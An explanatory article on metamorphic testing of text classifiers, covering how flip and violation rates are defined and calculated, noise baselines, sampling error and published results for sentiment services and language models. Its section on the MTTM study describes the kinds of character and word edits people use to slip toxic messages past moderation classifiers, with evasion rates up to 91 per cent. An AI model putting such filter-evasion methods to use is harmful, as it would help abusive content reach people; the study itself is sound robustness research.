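# How often small changes of wording flip the output of neural text classifiers

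## What is a metamorphic relation, and when does a text classifier violate one?

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs, without knowing the right output for any of them. A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Testers who apply the method to text classifiers usually expect two texts with the same meaning to get the same label. They make a small edit that should not matter, such as a typo or a synonym, and compare the classifier's labels for the original and edited texts. The violation rate is the share of pairs that break the expectation.

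*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The premise was that a man is playing the flute into a microphone, and the hypothesis was that a man is playing at a concert. GPT-4 correctly returned "neutral", since the man could be playing at home. The researchers then paraphrased both sentences, so that the hypothesis became "At a concert, a man is performing", and GPT-4 returned "entailment". The two answers cannot both be right, and a tester can see this without knowing which one is right. The experiment included about 560,000 such tests, and violation rates ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the relation tested.

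### What a classifier returns

Most classifiers compute a score for each label and turn the scores into probabilities. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, write the usual conversion as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of label i, the sum runs over all labels, and T is a positive number, the temperature, that sharpens or flattens the result. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability.

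Almost any edit changes a classifier's scores a little, but the label changes only if a different label gets the highest score. Suppose a two-label classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 on the original text and 0.48 on the edited one. The label flips, whereas a fall from 0.95 to 0.60, five times as large, doesn't change it. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, accordingly define "same output" for a classifier to mean that the same label has the highest score before and after the edit, however the scores otherwise change.

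Three kinds of text classifier are in use today. The oldest is the fine-tuned encoder, a network that first learns general patterns from a large body of text. A developer then trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Its output layer has one column per label, so the weights fix the number of labels and their meaning. XLM-EMO, for instance, recognises only four basic emotions, in 19 languages.

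A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to classify text, by writing an instruction that lists the labels and asks for one of them. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) compares two ways to get the label. Code can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each label, or it can let the model write a reply and match the reply to a label. The second way gives a label without probabilities, and that label can change even when nobody has edited the text. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model may give different replies to an identical prompt, sometimes even under settings meant to remove randomness.

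The newest kind is the typed decision model. It takes a text, a question and a list of options written in ordinary words, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. In one design, the software places a marker next to each option in the input, reads one score at each marker and converts the scores to probabilities as above. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reports that several such models came out in September and October 2026. It also cautions that a model belongs to this class because of its interface, and that a closed product may only read label probabilities from an ordinary language model.

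The three kinds of classifier seem close in quality, at least on emotion classification. Piccolo and colleagues compared them on ten emotion datasets in five languages. The best two decision models and the best language model, none of them trained on the task, scored on average about one point (out of 100) below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the true gap could be four or five points. A developer could reasonably pick any of the three, so it matters in practice how each behaves under small edits.

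### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a way to tell whether its output is correct, which software testers call a test oracle. Many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, and this is known as the oracle problem.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, the technical report that introduced the method, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but in a large network it is difficult to check that there is no shorter one. They proposed running the program again with the start and destination exchanged. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance must be the same, so a different distance exposes an error.

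For a text classifier, the usual oracle is a person who reads the text and writes down the right label. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that this does not scale. Failures can be rare and can depend on phrasing, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a classifier. A team that builds a product on a ready-made model often has no labelled data, because it never needed any for training. A tester has to think up a relation between outputs only once, and can then use it as an oracle for any number of unlabelled texts.

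The standard example is a program that computes sines to 100 digits. Hardly anyone could say what the last digit of sin(1.234) should be. But sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so if the program returns different values for 1.234 and π − 1.234, and rounding doesn't explain the difference, it contains a fault.

A program can also return a correct output despite a fault, so Chen and colleagues designed the method to build new tests from tests that the program had already passed. In one of their examples, a routine for solving systems of linear equations has a bug in the step that chooses which equation to work on next. The routine returns the correct solution for a certain system of three equations. When the second and third equations are swapped, which leaves the solution unchanged, it reports that there is no solution. Reordering the equations corresponds to paraphrasing the input to a text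 classifier.

### The rule and its two main forms

A metamorphic relation is a rule stating how a program's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a given way. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program, the x's are two or more inputs, Rᵢ is the input relation, and Rₒ is the output relation. Whenever Rᵢ holds, Rₒ must also hold. In the flute example, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". The original text x₁ is called the source input, and the edited text x₂ is called the follow-up input.

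A violation is a pair of inputs for which the input relation holds but the output relation does not. If a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning, the input relation fails, and counting the pair as a violation is a false alarm. This cannot happen with the sine function, because subtracting x from π is an exact operation. Paraphrasing is inexact, which causes much of the dispute over published violation rates.

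For a prompted language model, the wording of the instruction must also stay fixed. The model's input consists of the instruction and the text, and Cho and colleagues edit only the text. If both changed, either could have caused a different label.

Metamorphic relations for text classifiers take two main forms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced both to language processing as types of test. An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same after an edit that should not matter. For example, changing the place name in a review should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional relation requires the output to change in a stated way, or at least not to move in the wrong direction. For example, adding a negative phrase to a review should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

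A classifier violates an invariance relation on labels when the label flips, but it can violate a directional relation without a flip. For example, if adding "The service was awful" to the input raises the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.75, the classifier violates the directional relation even though the label stays "positive".

Whether an edit should change a classifier's output depends on the task. In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) use the example of changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza", which should reverse the output of a sentiment classifier. A topic classifier should presumably label both sentences as food. They also note that inserting random words rarely affects a text's topic but can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, which a grammar classifier has to detect.

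The right metamorphic relation also depends on the kind of output the classifier gives. Zheng and colleagues say "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should share a label when the choices are positive, neutral and negative, which seems right. But if the classifier returns a graded score, "excellent" should score higher, and a tester who required equal scores would report correct behaviour as a failure.

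### Families of minor edit

Manino and colleagues sort edits by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. The table uses a slightly finer division, which is more useful for reading the experimental literature, and applies it to one invented source input, "The food in Leeds was good." The last column lists other edits that researchers have used or proposed.

| Family | Follow-up input | Other edits of the same family |
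|---|---|---|
| Characters | The fopd in Leeds was good. | Swapped, deleted or look-alike characters |
| Words | The food in Leeds was nice. | Abbreviations; single words put into another language |
| Word order | In Leeds the food was good. | Shuffled sentences; a "because" clause moved elsewhere |
| Paraphrase | They serve good food in Leeds. | Active to passive; translation into another language and back |
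| Formatting | THE FOOD IN LEEDS WAS GOOD. | Extra spaces; repeated question marks |
| Irrelevant additions | The food in Leeds was good. Our train left at six. | A random web address |
| Names | The food in Derby was good. | People, countries, occupations |
| Tone | The food in Leeds was good! | Emphasising adverbs; emoji |

A sentiment classifier should label all eight follow-up inputs "positive", as it should the source.

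Formatting changes can cause violations even though they leave every word in place. In *LLMORPH*, a description of their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report a violation from extra spaces alone. They gave GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, a sentence stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. They told the model to write "unknown" if the passage did not contain the answer. It correctly wrote "unknown" for the original text, but answered "cirque" when random spaces were added. The task was question answering, not classification, but the test works the same way.

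Invariance is most doubtful for changes of tone. Researchers have proposed relations for sentiment analysis in which changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment. Under one relation in the literature, reversing the case of every character should change nothing, while under another, putting the nouns and adjectives in capitals should strengthen the sentiment. These distinctions mostly don't matter when a classifier returns only a label, but if it returns a score, the tester has to decide what effect capitals should have before running any tests.

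### From numerical programs to language

The method took about twenty years to reach language processing. Cho and colleagues searched for papers from 1998 to June 2024 that test a language system with explicitly stated metamorphic relations. They screened 1,024 papers and kept 44, leaving out those concerned only with bias. The earliest three date from 2018, and fourteen date from 2023. Research on robustness used the same kinds of edits slightly earlier. Manino and colleagues cite work from 2017 that replaced words with synonyms.

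Ribeiro and colleagues did much to make metamorphic testing familiar outside software engineering. In their method, CheckList, a tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation or coping with typos, and writes tests for each. These include invariance tests, directional tests and small sets of simple labelled examples. The paper won the best-paper award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Interest grew again after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and by May 2026 Zheng and colleagues, including T. Y. Chen of the 1998 report, had reviewed 93 studies that connect metamorphic testing with large language models.

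Cho and colleagues extracted 191 distinct relations for 24 language tasks from the 44 papers, and they publish them online as the *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*. The most common output relation is that the output stays the same. Sentiment analysis has 32 relations, general text classification 17, content moderation 11 and toxicity detection 10. These counts are a poor guide to how thoroughly researchers have studied a task, since 20 of the 32 sentiment relations come from a single paper. None of the 24 tasks is a clinical decision such as medical triage, so testers in that area have to adapt general relations or write new ones.

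### Wrong, but which one?

If a classifier violates an invariance relation and the edit really did preserve the meaning, at least one of the two outputs must be wrong, but the violation does not show which. In the flute case, the first answer was right and the second wrong, but someone had to read the sentences to find that out. With three or more labels, both answers can be wrong. A tester therefore cannot convert a violation rate into an error rate without the correct labels.

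The absence of violations proves even less, because a classifier that makes the same mistake on both texts satisfies the relation. In roughly 27 per cent of the test groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the relation held although the output for the source input was wrong. A classifier that labels every text "positive" is useless, yet it never violates an invariance relation on labels. A directional relation that requires the label to change, such as the one about loving and hating pizza, exposes this classifier on the first pair. A modest set of labelled examples also exposes it, and Manino and colleagues advise practitioners to run both kinds of test.

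## How is a violation rate calculated?

The violation rate, which Cho and colleagues call the failure rate, is the number of violations divided by the number of pairs tested. For an invariance relation on labels, it equals the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the follow-up input gets a different label from the source input. Researchers also report related quantities under similar names, and the same experiment can yield 2 per cent or 10 per cent depending on which quantity they report.

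### One edit per text

Suppose a tester runs a two-label classifier on 1,000 texts and on one edited version of each. The tester knows the correct label for every text, and the edits do not change the correct labels. The classifier labels 900 of the original texts correctly. After the edits, 60 of those correct answers become wrong, and 40 of the 100 wrong answers become right.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
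|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong before the edit | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

These four counts are enough to calculate all the common measures.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | pairs with two different labels / all pairs | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Consistency | 1 − flip rate | 90% |
| Attack success rate | right answers that turned wrong / right answers before the edit | 60/900 = 6.7% |
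| Accuracy drop | accuracy before − accuracy after | 90% − 88% = 2 points |
| Strict accuracy | texts labelled correctly in every version / all texts | 840/1,000 = 84% |

Only the last three require the right labels.

The attack success rate comes from research in which someone searches for edits that cause a failure. It usually leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before any edit, since an attacker gains nothing there. But some papers divide by all texts, which would give 6.0 per cent here, and others divide by the number of edits they generated. The rate therefore means little unless the paper states the denominator. If an attacker tried 20 edits on each of the 900 texts and exactly one edit worked on each of 60 texts, dividing by edits would give 60/18,000, or 0.3 per cent.

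The names of the measures can also cause confusion. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned encoder, on about 200 short reviews. For typos, synonyms and word order, it reports a "consistency score", defined as in the table. For added negations, it reports a "flip accuracy" of 28.5 per cent. A flip is correct here because the negation should change the label, so the violation rate was 71.5 per cent.

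With a prompted language model, the tester also has to decide what to do with replies that match no label. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, excluded between 3.2 and 8.7 per cent of responses for this reason. Exclusions of this size can change the flip rate noticeably. Suppose that 1,000 pairs contain 100 flips and another 50 pairs in which a reply matches no label. The flip rate is 10.5 per cent if the tester drops those 50 pairs and 15 per cent if the tester counts them as violations.

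Some testing tools reduce the rate to a pass or a fail. Giskard's *Metamorphic tests* documents a software library in which an invariance test passes when the share of unchanged predictions exceeds a threshold, set to 0.5 by default. A classifier that flips on 49 per cent of pairs therefore passes at that threshold.

### Why accuracy can hide flips

In the example, accuracy fell by only 2 points although a tenth of the labels changed, because most of the losses and gains cancelled out. The accuracy change can never exceed the flip rate, and this is easy to prove. Let N be the number of texts, and let

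- b be the number of right answers that turn wrong,
- c be the number of wrong answers that turn right,
- w be the number of wrong answers that turn into a different wrong answer.

Every flip belongs to exactly one of these groups, since the right label is the same before and after the edit and a right answer cannot turn into another right answer. Therefore

|accuracy change| = |b − c|/N ≤ (b + c)/N ≤ (b + c + w)/N = flip rate

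The first inequality holds because b and c cannot be negative, and the second because w cannot be negative. The two measures are equal only if all the changes in correctness are in the same direction and w is zero. With two labels w is always zero, but with more labels a classifier can change many answers without affecting accuracy.

A large drop in accuracy shows that many outputs flipped, but many can also flip when accuracy barely changes. If a classifier with two labels is 90 per cent accurate on both the original texts and the paraphrases, its flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent.

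*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' answers vary between paraphrases in ways that accuracy scores don't show. It tested 13 language models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, but not on text classification. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and those that either GPT-4.1-mini or a separate entailment model judged to differ in meaning. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic filter in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

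The researchers then graded every answer, marking those to factual questions "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Their main measure, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. Accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, while mismatch rates reached 23 per cent.

The clearest case is Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, on 385 questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. It got 16.9 per cent right both on the original wording and by majority vote, yet the mismatch rate was 23.1 per cent, or about 89 questions. The other figures that Faghih and colleagues publish imply that the model lost about 22 correct answers and gained about 22. The remaining 45 or so questions moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". In the notation above, b and c cancelled, and w was about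 as large as both together.

The mismatch rate can be higher or lower than the flip rate per pair. If one paraphrase in eight gets a different grade from the rest, the majority vote doesn't change, but if five in eight do, the question counts as a full mismatch. I expect cancellation to be just as common in text classification, since the proof doesn't depend on the task, but the 23 per cent figure does not carry over.

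Tests that compare average scores have the same weakness. Giskard's library includes one that checks whether the mean score stays about the same after the edit. If an edit raises the probability of "positive" by 0.4 on half the texts and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the mean does not change.

### Several edits per text

Testers often make several edits of each text and ask whether any of them causes a flip. With k edits per text, the share of texts with at least one flip is

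F_any = (number of texts i for which f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) for some j from 1 to k) / N

where xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th edited version of text xᵢ. *PSF-Med* uses this measure and calls it the flip rate, although it isn't a rate per pair.

F_any, the share of texts whose label flips under at least one of k edits, depends heavily on k. Suppose that each edit flips 2 per cent of labels and the tester makes ten edits of each text. If flips are independent, a text keeps its label through all ten edits with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, so about 18 per cent of texts flip at least once. If the same texts flip every time, the share stays at 2 per cent. If no text flips more than once, the share reaches its maximum of 20 per cent. Papers that report 2 per cent and 18 per cent may therefore have tested equally stable classifiers.

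Strict accuracy has the same property, since one wrong answer on any version fails the text. Faghih and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 answered 94.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly in the original wording and 89.7 per cent on average over all wordings, but its strict accuracy was only 70.0 per cent. With about eight paraphrases per problem, independent errors would have put strict accuracy below 40 per cent, so the errors must have been concentrated on some of the problems. But they weren't confined to the same few problems, or strict accuracy would have stayed near 90 per cent. Real data seem to lie between these two extremes, and one has to measure to find out where.

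The share of all pairs of versions that disagree is a measure that depends less on k. If one of eleven wordings gets a different answer from the others, 10 of the 55 pairs disagree, or 18 per cent, whereas F_any counts the text as a complete failure. On a subset of 500 questions, the two measures ranked the models in *PSF-Med* in the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Either measure is therefore usually adequate for comparing models within one study, but comparing violation rates between studies requires the same measure and number of edits.

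The rate per pair is appropriate for estimating how often a single rewording changes the outcome for a user. F_any is more relevant when someone can keep rewording a text until the classifier gives the output they want.

### Sampling error

Karanam and Bhargav report 98.5 per cent consistency after typos, which corresponds to 3 flips in 200 texts, and 100 per cent after synonym replacement. They give no confidence intervals. For 3 flips in 200, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 per cent, so the true flip rate could be a third of the observed 1.5 per cent or nearly three times as high.

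Zero flips don't imply a rate of zero. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 200 pairs this is about 1.5 per cent, so the synonym result is compatible with the same flip rate as the typo result. A paired test, which accounts for both edits being made to the same texts, leads to the same conclusion. Three texts flipped after a typo only and none after a synonym only, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in four.

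Measuring a small flip rate takes a large sample. A tester needs roughly 750 independent pairs to estimate a rate of about 2 per cent to within one percentage point either way. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flip.

The word "independent" matters here, because ten edits of one text are not ten independent tests. If a text is ambiguous, several of its edited versions will probably flip together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pairs by

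1 + (k − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between flips on edits of the same text. With 200 texts, ten edits of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 pairs carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. An interval calculated from 2,000 would be less than half as wide as it should be.

In practice, testers usually calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap, which doesn't require knowing ρ. They draw 200 source texts at random with replacement, keep all ten edits of each text drawn, calculate the flip rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 2,000 repetitions. It tested 25 language models that judge other texts by choosing from a fixed set of labels, so they count as text classifiers here.

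They also found that models come in clusters. Their 25 models came from only eight developers, one of which supplied seven, and models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods. If they had treated all 25 as independent, they would have concluded that rewording had a practically meaningful effect on all four of their tasks. After grouping the models by developer, they could conclude this for only two. Few papers in this field make such a correction, so general claims about language models should probably have wider error bars.

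### Averages over edits, tasks and labels

Most papers summarise many flip rates in one number, which may be a pooled rate or an unweighted average. A pooled rate divides all violations by all pairs, so the largest groups dominate. An unweighted average gives every task or relation the same weight. Over the four tasks that Cho and colleagues tested, the pooled violation rate is 18 per cent, lower than the unweighted average of 22 per cent, because the two tasks with the most tests had the lowest rates. Both methods are valid, but neither describes a particular system in use, where some kinds of text and edit are much more common than others.

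Averages over labels can mislead more seriously. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a language model to label almost 3,000 incident logs from a British police force, split into 3,850 segments. The model labelled each segment for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They ran it five times on each unchanged segment, at a setting that adds some randomness. The most common label was "none" in 85 per cent of cases, and all five runs agreed in the vast majority of these. When the most common label was "strong" evidence, all five agreed in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

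An overall flip rate for this classifier would mostly describe the 85 per cent of logs with nothing in them. The logs of people who might need help are in the other 15 per cent, where the labels were much less stable. When one label is far more common than the others, a tester should therefore report the rate separately for each label.

### Repeated runs as a baseline

A prompted language model can change its label even when the text stays the same, as in the police study, so a flip after an edit may not be caused by the edit. The tester has to run identical inputs more than once to distinguish these flips from ones the edit caused. This is rarely necessary with a fine-tuned encoder, which normally returns the same label for the same text on the same machine.

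The most recent measurements are in Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. The task was to decide whether documents about a blood glucose meter satisfy a given requirement, with the labels "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Suzuki tested 70 prompts on seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. Suzuki sent each prompt five times on each of two days, with the least random settings the service accepted.

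Within a single day, ten of the fourteen combinations of model and service changed the label on at least one of the 70 prompts, and the worst did so on 18. The probability that two runs of the same prompt gave different labels ranged from 0 to 13.7 per cent. A tester who measured the effect of typos on the worst combination by running each text once would have seen nearly 14 per cent of pairs flip even if typos had no effect. The prompts were all at least about 12,000 characters long, and labels for a one-line review may vary less.

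Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model always choose the most probable word, does not eliminate the noise. Several services reject or ignore this setting. Even where it works, the server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the composition of the batch affects how the arithmetic is rounded. Suzuki confirmed this on an open model, Gemma 4 31B. With eight simultaneous streams of requests, the label changed on 5 of 70 prompts under ordinary processing. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, all outputs were identical, but the run took 18 per cent longer. A tester who can run the model this way doesn't need a baseline for noise.

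One of Google's models labeled each prompt the same way in all five runs on a given day, but the labels for one or two prompts differed between days. Source and follow-up inputs should therefore be run close together in time, because otherwise a change in the service could look like an effect of the edit.

Bellibatlu and colleagues included the baseline in their measure. They gave each model an item with an instruction, repeated the identical prompt, then reworded the instruction and ran that version twice. They calculated the effect of rewording as the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between identical prompts. Unlike most metamorphic tests, theirs reworded the instruction rather than the judged text, but the calculation is the same.

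Two of their results show why the comparison with identical prompts matters. One of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models, asked whether statements were factually correct, changed its label on 4.4 per cent of items after rewording and on none when the prompt was identical. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked to rate the coherence of summaries from one to five, changed its rating on 38.4 per cent of items after rewording and on 33.0 per cent when the prompt was identical. Although its rate after rewording was much higher than the Haiku model's, the difference between its own two rates is only 5.4 points, with an interval that includes zero.

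Subtraction has a weakness that some algebra makes clear. Suppose a two-label classifier returns "positive" with probability q on the source text and q′ on the edited text, and that separate runs are independent. The source and follow-up labels differ with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q). Two runs on the source differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and two runs on the edited text with probability 2q′(1 − q′). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

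(q − q′)²

This is zero when the edit has no effect, but squaring makes moderate effects look tiny. An edit that moves the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 1 percentage point to the flip rate, and one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 16. If the tester repeats only the source text, the second edit appears to have no effect, because the label changes 50 per cent of the time both between repeats of the source and between the source and the edited text. The tester should therefore repeat both versions, and should distrust the result for a very noisy classifier. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions where agreement on identical prompts is below 90 per cent, which excludes the DeepSeek result above.

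Cho and colleagues checked for noise differently. They took all 99,099 test groups that had violated a relation in their main experiment and ran each nine more times. Of these groups, 28 per cent failed all ten times, 62 per cent failed at least six, and 8 per cent never failed again. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern.

That seems right for the overall rate but not for the individual failures. They did not re-run the groups that had passed, some of which would surely have failed on another attempt. The first run was no more prone to failure than any other, so on average about as many new failures should appear in a second run as disappear. The overall rate stays roughly the same, but the list of failing texts changes considerably. The published distribution implies that about 60 per cent of the original failures would recur in any one later run. A developer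 who wants to fix particular failures should first check that they are repeatable.

Texts whose labels change between identical runs also tend to be sensitive to wording. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, a language model labelled 200 add-ons at temperature zero. Eleven labels changed between identical runs, and 18 changed between two versions of the prompt. Seven add-ons changed labels in both comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. Repeated runs are thus also an easy way to find borderline texts before anyone edits them.

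A tester can also reduce the noise instead of subtracting it, by running each input several times and comparing the most common labels. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) does this for 428 reports of software issues, with three runs per prompt, and also reports the share of issues that got the same label in all three. The resulting flip rate applies to a system that takes a majority vote, but most systems in use presumably run the model only once.

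Repeated runs show whether an edit has any effect beyond noise, but showing that one kind of edit matters more than another requires a second baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flipped in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it flipped in 14.1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9 per cent rate alone is not enough to show gender bias.

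The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase is about the same size as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues had a smaller model decide whether patients could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of the text changed by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 per cent. They therefore matched each paraphrase in size to the edit under study. In 24 comparisons on medical triage questions, 14 edits had a larger effect than the noise between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not have a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

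## How often do ordinary edits change the label?

Ordinary edits are small changes that a tester makes by a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym, without searching for one that makes the classifier fail. In most published tests, between 0 and 25 per cent of these edits change the label. Rates for commercial content moderation services have been as high as 84 per cent, but those tests used edits that imitate how people try to get past a filter.

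### Commercial services, 2019 to 2023

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for sentiment on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The source inputs were tweets to airlines. The table gives the percentage of tests that violated each invariance relation.

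| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word replaced with another | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Random web address or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| One character swapped with its neighbour | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place name changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Person's name changed | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

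Almost all of these figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that most relations had about 500 tests. With 500 tests, a rate of 10 per cent is accurate to within roughly 2.7 points. The gap between Google and Microsoft on typos is therefore probably real, but the gap between BERT and RoBERTa may be due to chance.

Averaged over the five relations, RoBERTa had the lowest rate, at 6.0 per cent, followed by Microsoft at 6.8, BERT at 8.2, Amazon at 14.3 and Google at 15.1. Surprisingly, models trained on film reviews could match or beat services whose makers listed social media as a use.

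Ribeiro and colleagues' rates are lower than the true flip rates because they counted a violation only if the predicted label changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. For BERT and RoBERTa, they treated a probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as "neutral". If an edit lowered that probability from 0.70 to 0.62, the label changed from "positive" to "neutral", but the tweet still passed. They also ran many more tests than they published, and chose ones with high failure rates for the table. The published figures don't show which of these two opposing effects is larger.

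The same two encoders were less stable on another task. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned them to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning, and both were about 91 per cent accurate. A swapped character caused a violation in 18.2 per cent of pairs for BERT and 12.0 per cent for RoBERTa, at least three times their rates on tweets. Synonyms caused one in about 13 per cent of pairs for both. Reversing the order of the two questions, without changing their wording, caused one in 4.4 per cent of pairs for BERT and 2.2 per cent for RoBERTa.

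The highest rates for commercial services come from content moderation. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Perspective, the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei, and research models based on BERT. They studied 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese to learn how people alter offensive text to get it past a filter. Annotators judged 1,476 toxic and found deliberate alterations in 121 of those. The researchers derived eleven kinds of edit from these 121 messages and applied them to abusive, pornographic and spam messages.

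The tests used only source messages that the system had already labelled as toxic. A violation was an edited message that the system labelled as harmless. The table gives the range of violation rates for abusive messages, in per cent. It leaves out one kind of character edit that every system handled correctly.

| | Perspective | Baidu | Huawei | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to characters | 19–73 | 0–28 | 2–76 | 53–91 |
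| Edits to words | 58–84 | 0–38 | 0–77 | 84–89 |
| Harmless text added around the message | 42 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Number of source messages | 1,306 | 985 | 598 | 659 |

These rates are much higher than those for sentiment partly because the edits were not random. The researchers altered the words most typical of toxic messages, which a moderation classifier presumably relies on. They chose these words by a rule, without consulting the classifier, but the rule comes close to an attack. The rates are weak evidence of how often an accidental typo would change a moderation decision. They also cover only one direction, because nobody edited harmless messages to see whether the services would start to block them.

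The table can't be used to rank the services either. Perspective and the research model apparently received English messages, while Baidu and Huawei received Chinese ones. Huawei's service also recognised only 598 of 1,515 abusive messages before any edits, and its violation rate excludes the roughly 60 per cent it missed.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on current versions of the services, so the commercial rates are best read as historical. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, but it examined more broadly whether they block too much or too little when hate speech targets a particular group or varies in its language. It also noted that little research covers services other than Perspective and OpenAI's. Google's Jigsaw unit has announced that it is retiring Perspective, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from that announcement.

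### Thirty-six relations and three language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They drew 1,000 texts from each of four datasets and applied up to 36 metamorphic relations. Where an input had two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, they edited each part alone and both together, and counted these as separate tests. This produced about 178,000 groups of inputs, which they ran on three language models, for 561,267 tests in all. Overall, the models violated the relations in 18 per cent of tests. The rate was 14 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4, 18 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 21 per cent for Hermes 2, an open model.

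Only one of the four tasks required a label from a fixed set, so "violation" meant something different from task to task.

| Task | Output | Outputs count as equal if | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Free text | A similarity score is high enough | 12% |
| Inference | One of three labels | The labels are identical | 17% |
| Sentiment | A number | The numbers differ by at most 0.1 | 25% |
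| Relation extraction | Free text | A similarity score is high enough | 32% |

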